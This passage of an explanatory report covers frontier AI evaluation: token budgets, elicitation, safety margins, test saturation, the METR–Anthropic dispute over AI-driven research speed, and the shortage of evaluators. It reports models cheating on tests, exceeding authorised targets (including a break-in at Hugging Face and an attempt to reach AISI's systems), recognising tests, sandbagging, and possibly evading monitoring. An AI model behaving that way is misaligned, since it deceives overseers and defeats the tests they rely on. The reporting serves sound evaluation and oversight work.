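AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate would rise by an average of 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped at 4 million tokens would measure a success rate of about 10% and could easily conclude that the model was far from a threshold it would cross with 50 million.

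An attacker could afford the larger budget. An AISI run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay more because they have to run many tasks several times each to get a reliable estimate.

A small token budget also hides the capabilities that evaluators most need to measure, because tasks that take people longer tend to need more tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On narrower cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Measured progress among models released over the previous year was also about 60% faster at the larger budget.

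Evaluators can check whether a larger budget would still help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* estimates the improvement at the end of a test as

*g* = (*s*(*B*) − *s*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase would add if the recent trend continued. If success rises from 60% to 63% over the last doubling, *g* is about 10 points. The paper treats anything below 1 point as weak growth. All ten models in its main cyber test were above that level at 50 million tokens, so even those scores were still lower bounds.

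The gains were much smaller on some other benchmarks. Raising the budget above the usual level added about 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budgets were already large, and 0.3 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Repeated submissions, however, raised success on HealthBench by about 14 points. A score that has stopped rising with a larger budget may therefore still rise when evaluators change something else.

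### The password experiments of 2024

Evaluators can also train a model further to bring out an ability that prompts have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well this works on models whose hidden abilities they could measure. They trained the models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to perform like a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the full ability without the password.

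On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others, including some that the team had locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, usually recovered most of the ability too.

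The method did worse when the examples were often wrong or the model could not imitate them well, and adding more examples didn't help. It may therefore fail to recover abilities beyond those of the people who write the examples. The researchers had also inserted the hidden abilities themselves, and naturally hidden ones might be harder to recover.

If an evaluator trains a model extensively, a higher score may reflect what the model learned from that training as well as what it could already do. A single example can teach very little about programming, so if training on one example restores a model's programming performance, that is good evidence that the model already had the ability. Whether the ability is new matters less for a model with public weights, because attackers can train it further themselves.

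### How large should a safety margin be?

Later elicitation may reveal more capability in the same model, so a developer that waits for a score to reach its threshold may act too late. The developer can leave a safety margin by acting at a lower score, as with Google DeepMind's alert thresholds.

A developer can set a margin by estimating two kinds of later improvement. Users may find better ways to use the current model, and the company may produce a stronger model before it next runs the tests and installs safeguards. If *T* is the threshold expressed as a time horizon, *E* is the factor by which better elicitation might raise the measured horizon, and *G* is the expected growth from new models, the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches

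*T* / (*E* × *G*).

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours. If the developer tested with a small budget, *E* might be 7, as in AISI's results. If horizons double before the safeguards are ready, *G* is 2, and the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches about 2.9 hours. If *E* were only 2, it could wait until the measured horizon reached 10 hours.

The choice of *E* is uncertain because the gain from better elicitation varies widely. When the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, one slightly older model's cyber horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of 6, compared with 7 for the leading models. AISI found that newer models generally benefit more from extra computing, so a margin based on past models may be too small for the next one. The ARC-AGI-3 results add a different problem, because testing larger budgets on the Standard harness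 would not have shown what a better harness could do.

*G* is also uncertain, because the apparent rate of progress depends on the budget. Many thresholds have no natural unit either. A developer may promise to act when a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, but no formula converts points on a virology exam into such help, so specialists have to judge the margin.

A very wide margin can restrict legitimate researchers long before a model is dangerous. A company that runs its own model can start with a moderate margin, retest when someone finds a better elicitation method and tighten its safeguards. But once a company publishes the weights, it can't recall them, so its margin has to cover every improvement in elicitation for as long as people use the model.

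### How often do models recognise tests?

Ordinary elicitation failures happen when the evaluators' methods don't bring out a capability the model has. A model might also change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Li and colleagues collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of three companies' model families. Models can therefore recognise many tests, though far from perfectly. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the result shows how well they can recognise a test when prompted, but not how often they consider whether they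 are being tested when nobody asks.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions, in its written reasoning, that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite two such counts. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in up to a third of runs on some tests of scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the rate at which a model mentioned being tested rose from about 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by an Apollo researcher, gives the same final figure, but its published summary attributes the starting rate to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the final figure is better established than the starting one. All these percentages come from different tests and can't be combined into a trend. They also don't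 capture cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

Ordinary training can unintentionally increase this awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. OpenAI reports that such reasoning increased during training aimed at capabilities, and that the increase also appeared in capability evaluations and games. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate at which the open OLMo models mentioned being tested.

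The evidence on how models behave when they know they are being tested is mixed. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and less common when they added it. But awareness accounted for only part of the difference, and Hobbhahn said his team did not fully know why. Research by Goodfire and AISI, described in the OLMo study, found that models that more often mention a test also appear safer than they are.

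Other studies found weaker effects, including two cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026). Knecht and colleagues found that mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the "compliance gap", the difference in how often a model complies in different settings, and found that it exceeded 1% in only 5 of 25 models.

Most of these studies concern whether a model behaves well, and awareness of being tested is an obvious problem for measuring that. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. Capability tests are less vulnerable, because awareness lowers a capability score only if it also makes the model try less hard.

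### Cheating and the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating usually raises a score, so a score may not be a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI tested on cyber tasks tried to cheat in some runs, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found these attempts with an automated monitor that may miss some, so the true rates could be higher.

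When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. During one task that was accidentally unsolvable, a model tried to gain access to AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

Reported rates of cheating vary a lot between studies. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) note that earlier audits of Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, had found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of runs. They ran 22 models on 23 of the challenges with three versions of the instructions, audited all 1,518 runs, and concluded that cheating had raised pass rates far above what the models could achieve without it. Better instructions may reduce cheating, since METR also thinks that a task's wording affects how often models cheat.

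OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a test that OpenAI designed after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement may be real, but the evidence for it comes from the developer's own test of one known kind of failure.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much cheating can affect a capability estimate. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and it calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

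| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Scoring the run as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Excluding the run avoids this, but when METR excluded such runs, it lost all its data for several of the long tasks it needed most. The resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time human work.

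METR had no robust time-horizon estimate for the model but still judged that it could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks suggested that it was not far ahead of competing models. The time-horizon test alone could not have supported that conclusion.

### Do models hide dangerous abilities on purpose?

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would undermine a rule-out argument more than cheating would, because it makes a dangerous model look safe. Models can do it when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a target score on MMLU exam questions and compared the results with their normal performance. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at underperforming.

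The evidence that models do this without instructions is weaker. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which some models strategically underperformed without a direct instruction, but the researchers had constructed the scenarios. None of these works reports how often models hide a dangerous ability on their own initiative in a real evaluation.

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable, so frequent cheating isn't evidence that a model is hiding a weapons skill, which would require it to look less capable. Recognising a test might help a model do either, but it doesn't show that the model has a reason to conceal anything.

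METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch more worrying tendencies. This argument becomes weaker as models improve. METR said it might worry more about a future model with much less visible misconduct, because that model might have learned to evade the monitoring. A score of 0% on a misconduct test is therefore reassuring only if evaluators have other reasons to trust it.

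Evaluators would like to detect sandbagging from a model's answers alone. One possible method is borrowed from psychologists, who use it to identify patients exaggerating memory problems. Guessing on 100 questions with four options gives about 25 correct answers, with a standard error of about 4, so a person who gets only 12 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* tested this method on small models instructed to underperform, and they did not produce scores well below chance.

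In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of specialists to identify which of five models another team had trained to underperform on some tests. Two had been trained to do so, and three were harmless decoys. After 160 person-hours in which they could not train the models, the specialists had classified only one of the five correctly. They had missed one underperforming model and accused all three decoys. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

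The training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. One correct example from the test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. But the training sometimes improved the decoys too, so the specialists still struggled to tell which models were sandbagging. To judge how dangerous a model is, an evaluator needs its full score more than they need to know whether it underperformed on purpose. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples from the test to remove any sandbagging.

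The result comes from a single game with one team of specialists, and the researchers had built the underperformance into the models. This probably made the underperformance harder to detect, because the models did not need to reason about it in writing. It may also have been easier to remove than sandbagging that a model adopted to serve its own goal. The remedy requires permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack, and a correct example to train it on. A specialist can write such an example for most virology questions, but there may be nobody who can write one for AI research that goes beyond what people have done.

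## What happens when models outgrow the tests?

When a model passes a test of a dangerous capability, the developer can no longer use that test to rule the capability out, but the pass doesn't prove that the model could cause real harm. The developer then has to find that proof, build a harder test or make a judgement without either.

### How a test stops being informative

Saturation is the point at which models score so high on a test that it no longer tells them apart or shows how capable they are. Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, explains the loss. It places models and questions on one scale and gives the chance of a correct answer as

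*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The information that one answer gives about ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). This is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of being right, but only about 0.01 when it is right 99% of the time. An evaluator would need about 25 of those easy questions to learn as much as from one that the model gets right half the time. Near the top of the scale, the few remaining failures may also come from faulty questions, not from gaps in the model's ability.

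A test can saturate without a new model. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of memory flaws of one common type. With a new harness called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Anyone who had used the 5% score to rule out the skill would have been proved wrong after the model was already public.

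Saturation also weakens a rule-out argument before the model passes every test. Suppose an attack requires five skills and a model fails a test of each. If each test has an independent 20% chance of giving false reassurance, the chance that all five do so is about 0.03%. Once the model passes four of the tests, the developer can still argue that it lacks the fifth skill, but the chance of false reassurance is now 20%. Real tests share weaknesses, such as a poor harness, so the 0.03% figure is too low, but the chance of false reassurance still rises as the model passes more tests.

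### The cost of harder tests

Harder cybersecurity tests can be expensive to build. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, the company's chief executive, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

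A useful benchmark needs many software flaws. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 5% takes 59 straight failures, so a test with a separate flaw for each attempt would cost about $3 million to $6 million in flaws alone. The flaws also lose their value when somebody else finds and fixes them, but an evaluator who keeps them secret leaves the software's users exposed.

Canal said that one frontier AI company dismissed the problem because its model could search the open internet for new flaws. Finding some would be strong evidence that the model has a dangerous capability, but if it found none, nobody would know whether there had been any to find. This approach would also mean sending a hacking agent after real systems, which is hard to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face.

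Running the tests adds to the cost. A successful run on the UK institute's Zero Energy network cost as little as $168, which is cheap for an attacker. But an evaluator comparing ten models on 50 such tasks, with six attempts at each, needs 3,000 runs, or about $500,000 at that price. According to Axios, computing costs are making some accurate security benchmarks unaffordable. Cisco built its own test for its open security models because it had no better way to measure them. That test helps Cisco but doesn't give outsiders a common measure.

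Tests of a model's ability to do AI research need results that the model can't have read. METR and Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety evaluations, adds that Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers had very little time, so the result is a lower bound. One problem with five insights is also a small test, and once its creators publish the work, later models may learn the answers in training.

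### Decisions made without a decisive test

OpenAI has often acted on the possibility that a model has a dangerous capability. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. That August it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and in September it designated the model Critical. The August statement meant only that the evidence did not exclude the capability, but the designation committed OpenAI to treating the model as having it.

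Such a change is easier to support in cybersecurity, because a model can demonstrate much of the skill on real software in an isolated environment. OpenAI's browser test, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, is evidence of this kind. In December, the UK institute published results on Zero Energy that supported the rating. Biology offers no comparable demonstration, so a biological rating can remain precautionary for years.

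Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was also precautionary. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the model was the first to trigger AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices make biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic released the model with the protections and said it had ruled out the need for the next level.

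Anthropic now uses two thresholds for help with making chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities in July 2026, and did the same for Opus 5.5 in September. In its report on Opus 5, Anthropic assessed overall ability by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, and concluded that Opus 5 was no more capable. Such a comparison is quick and often sound, but it carries over any mistake in the assessment of the earlier model.

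The wording of CB-2 matters as much as any test score. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier text focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The revised text requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face the new version is harder to reach, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best specialist. The laboratory trial with novices can't resolve this, since neither version is about novices.

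### Has AI sped up Anthropic's own research?

The best-documented dispute of this kind is over whether AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, the threshold the company set for AI research. A sharp acceleration could produce new and risky capabilities before anyone has tests or safeguards for them.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration in research well before AI could do all of it alone. METR had more information than most readers, and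 its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an unpublished supplement and five passages missing from the public report.

Claude Mythos Preview made the question more pressing, because Anthropic's staff said it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic still did not attribute the model's jump in ability to AI, for reasons summarised in *Section 2*. The company could confidently trace some of the gains to human researchers' advances, and early claims of large gains from AI had not held up when investigated. It also noted that the measured trend reflected the tools used to build the model, not the model itself, and that a fourfold gain in productivity does not make progress four times faster.

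The last of those reasons is right in principle, but people disagree about the size of the discount. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold increase in the speed of labour would be enough. A simple way to compare them is to assume that progress rises as a fixed power of productivity:

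progress = productivity^*α*.

Anthropic's estimate gives *α* = log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19, and Redwood's gives log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43. If staff really were four times as productive, progress would be 1.3 times as fast by the first estimate and 1.8 times by the second. If they were 12 times as productive, it would be 1.6 times as fast by the first and 2.9 times by the second. The same survey answer can therefore put Anthropic well below or well above its threshold.

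Other evidence uses still other units. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analysed how much code Anthropic's staff merge into its software. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index of how much research work AI does, and The Indian Express reports informal staff polls. The last row of the table gives the benchmark trend that METR's published case relies on most.

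| Measure | Result | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | 8 times as much per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024 | Volume | The code may be longer or worse, and coding is only part of research |
| Staff polls | About 12 times as productive in October 2026 | People's own impressions | Quick answers, and one person's output is not the company's |
| Work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, from under 1% in February | Share of the work | A share does not measure speed |
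| Benchmark trend | 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 | Progress on tasks that are easy to mark | It includes progress that AI did not cause |

Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, the company's overall progress could have sped up by less than a factor of two, because research also depends on experiments and computing power.

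The share of work that Claude leads can overstate or understate how much AI speeds up the work. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the work would be only about 1.35 times faster overall, because the other 74% would take as long as before. But AI also helps people with most of that 74%, since more than 90% of the measured work involves it at least as a collaborator. The index doesn't show how much time this help saves.

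Staff polls are the weakest of the four. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself treated them as very weak evidence. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR doubted even those estimates.

#### What METR measured

METR's later investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside explanation, says Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, and compares their slopes. If the score rose by 10 points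 a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio of the slopes would be 1.9.

Anthropic's figures had been rising towards that number. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Much of the gap therefore comes from later data rather than a different reading of the same data.

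The two sides were also not measuring quite the same thing. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic said it had not seen a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's estimate of about two covers acceleration from every cause, and METR then attributed about 80% of it to AI. If *R* is the total rate of progress compared with the earlier rate and *f* is AI's share of the increase, progress with AI's contribution alone would be

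1 + *f*(*R* − 1)

times the earlier rate. With *R* = 2 and *f* = 0.8, this comes to 1.8, just below the threshold. At the ends of METR's plausible range for *R*, 1.3 and 3, it comes to about 1.2 and 2.6. For AI alone to double the rate, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast. Anthropic's September statement and METR's central estimate can therefore both be true, though neither leaves a comfortable margin.

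The 80% is the least certain number in this calculation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but factors other than AI could also have contributed. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that came with reasoning models, whose scores grew two to three times as fast as those of other models on three of four measures. That change coincided with new training methods and more computing power during use. METR thinks causes other than AI probably also played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

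METR listed errors that could push its result either way, and uncutnews.ch's German repost of its text, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes the main ones. The result may be too high if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, or if the gains are confined to tasks that are easy to verify. It may be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates real-world effects. Chan and Huamani add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's own team disagreed about the evidence.

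METR disagreed more directly with the risk report that Anthropic published in August. It read the public and private versions and other unpublished data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Later data can't account for this disagreement, because METR was criticizing what Anthropic told the public at the time.

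#### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, state that it had relied on redacted material and describe some of that material in general terms. It said it had seen no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but was not confident about this, and readers can't examine the analysis behind this view.

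Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He also promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy.

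His second reason is serious, but it justifies withholding the evidence only from competitors. A second evaluator or a government body could read the full report in confidence and say whether it reaches the same conclusion. A second opinion matters because METR itself says, in the uncutnews.ch text, that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. For now, the public has one organisation's judgement, although CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement with narrower redactions.

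### Should test results decide releases?

Disputes like this one leave a developer with a decision to make and no test that settles it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind often apply safeguards when they can't exclude a capability. The argument for this is that safeguards usually cost much less than the harm they might prevent. If a set of safeguards costs *C* and would prevent a harm *H* that otherwise has probability *p*, it is worth having when

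*p* × *H* > *C*.

If the harm would be $200 billion and the safeguards cost $100 million, *p* needs to be only 0.05% to justify the safeguards. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer doesn't need proof of danger before acting.

Precautionary reasoning can justify restricting almost anything. Once the tests saturate, developers can't rule out the dangerous capability in any new frontier model, so that finding no longer distinguishes one model from another. Restrictions also cause harm, for example by depriving defenders of a tool for finding security flaws. Precaution works best when safeguards are graded, so that weak suspicion leads to closer monitoring and only stronger evidence leads to a ban on some uses.

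Anthropic relies more on expert judgement and publishes its reasons. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy around risk reports and safety roadmaps. It also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for that condition is that a pause by one company achieves little if less careful ones carry on. Experts can also weigh evidence that fits no fixed threshold, and outsiders can criticise the published reasons, as METR did in May.

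A company can publish bad reasons, however, and it can change a standard that it wrote itself. Obsolete found that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before reaching the third. When the third level took effect in 2025, the policy contained general thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had published the later changes. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release that model but wrote that its process for such decisions "is breaking down".

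Expert judgement also depends on what the experts have seen. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who saw only public models could still reasonably argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. If the best-informed outsiders had to revise their views after seeing internal data, expert judgement based on published reports deserves less confidence than the experts' knowledge of the field suggests.

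A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with each claim tied to evidence. Barnett and Thiergart note that such arguments often rest on two doubtful assumptions: that a low score means the capability is absent, and that warning signs will appear before the danger does. They add that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a task might pick up the missing skill during use, from the material it is working with.

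The best reply is that a safety case need not claim that a model is incapable of harm. A developer can concede that the model is dangerous and argue that its safeguards would stop any misuse or catch any sabotage. Saturated capability tests don't weaken that argument, but the safeguards then need their own tests. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and discovered several new weaknesses. OpenAI could fix these, but a safety case that relied on the monitoring before the test would have been wrong.

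Critics of the whole approach say that a company should have to show that a model is safe, whereas now it may build and release the model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. They also say that voluntary testing makes companies look responsible and draws money and talent away from campaigns for binding law. Saturation strengthens the first complaint because when most results prove neither danger nor safety, most cases are settled by default, and at present the default usually favours the developer.

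Defenders reply that somebody has to be able to judge the proof. Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show that new medicines are safe, but regulators could enforce this only because scientists had ways to test medicines. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that no current method can establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, a strict requirement to prove safety would amount to a ban on new frontier models. Some critics want such a ban, and better tests would not change their minds. A rule that some models could pass would require evaluators to develop the evidence first, whoever carries the burden of proof.

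All these positions would miss unreleased models if they applied only at release. The models behind much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, were unreleased when METR studied them, so a rule about public release would not have covered them. Axios reports that some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training, which would require access to models that the public does not yet know exist.

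## How many qualified evaluators are there, and can the number grow quickly?

Outside testing needs people as well as access, and few organisations have the people. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few third-party evaluators can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. These evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety claims. The Forum represents the developers, who choose when to call in outsiders, but Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that advocates of mandatory audits also warn of the shortage. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one".

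### The organisations that test frontier models

METR's staffing is the best documented. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it in April 2026 as a 30-person nonprofit. Business Standard gives about 35 employees for the summer, and CNBC (2026) reports fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. In late November, METR listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff.

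Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The American government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money than its task seems to require. ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter and podcast, mentioned a figure of $10 million in September.

| Organisation | Staff, money or backing | Main subjects | Work on frontier models |
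|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 35 staff (summer 2026), fewer than 50 (October 2026); about $71 million in commitments over six months | Autonomy, AI research, monitoring of AI agents | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), research speed at Anthropic (November 2026) |
| Apollo Research | Team of six at OpenAI (November 2026) | Covert action by models against their developers | Alignment of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
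| Transluce | Small private group (October 2026) | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Agreement with OpenAI (November 2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body, with a team since November 2023 | Cyber, biology, loss of control | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy (December 2026) |
| US CAISI | Part of the Commerce Department; $10 million (September 2026) | National-security risks | Pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
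| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission; pays METR for technical help | The EU Code's four systemic risks | Receives developers' safety reports |
| Irregular | Private security company | Cyber | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026) |
| SecureBio and Panoplia Laboratories | Specialist biology groups | Biology | Biosecurity tests that OpenAI and Anthropic reported; a laboratory trial that Google DeepMind considered |
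| Faculty | Part of Accenture; Anthropic pays for its work (September 2026) | Safeguards and alignment | Placement of staff at Anthropic |

These entries can't be added up to give a total number of evaluators, because government institutes also employ people who do research or advise ministers, and some contractors mainly provide extra staff for a developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this extra staffing from checking a developer's conclusions and from testing a model with independent methods. A biology laboratory that designs a test because the developer has no biologists improves the developer's assessment, but it doesn't give the public a second opinion on it.

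### What "qualified" means

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a legal definition of a qualified evaluator. It treats external evaluators as adequately qualified if they have significant expertise in the risk, have skill and experience in testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets. In practice, meeting these criteria requires people from several professions.

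Machine-learning engineers build the test harness, run thousands of attempts and notice when a model has failed because of broken software. People with training in measurement decide how many tasks a test needs and what its score means. Specialists in biology or cybersecurity judge whether a task is a real obstacle for an attacker. According to the Frontier Model Forum, even an evaluator who only repeats a developer's test needs technical skill, knowledge of the risk and a grasp of statistics.

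A team can divide those skills among its members, but every member has to be careful about security, because one careless person can expose what the others are protecting. METR (2026) disclosed two notable attempts by outsiders to get into its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key for running public models. METR investigated with security consultants and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds unreleased models or a developer's research plans is a more attractive target than most nonprofits of its size, so it has to pay for stronger protection. Some work also requires government clearance to see classified information about attackers.

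Requiring independence rules out many otherwise qualified people. Developers employ a large share of the world's experts in frontier models, and even Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Someone who has just left a developer knows where to look for problems, but may also own its shares or hope to return. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, though it accepts large amounts of free computing from the companies for evaluations, research and engineering.

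These requirements explain why estimates of the shortage vary. Many auditors and lawyers can check whether a developer followed its written policy, but there may be almost no virologists with clearance, machine-learning experience and no ties to a developer.

### Does METR lack people or money?

In the summer of 2026, Barnes told Business Insider that METR had raised plenty of money but was struggling to hire enough researchers because talent was scarce. Business Standard's report on the interview adds that METR's job postings offered up to $503,000 a year and that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months.

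METR's finances support her view. If each employee costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, 35 people cost $17.5 million, so the $71 million in commitments would last about four years. METR could double its staff and still have enough money for two years. Some of the commitments may be for later years or particular projects, but METR's funding had clearly grown beyond the $13.6 million in contributions that CNBC reports for 2024.

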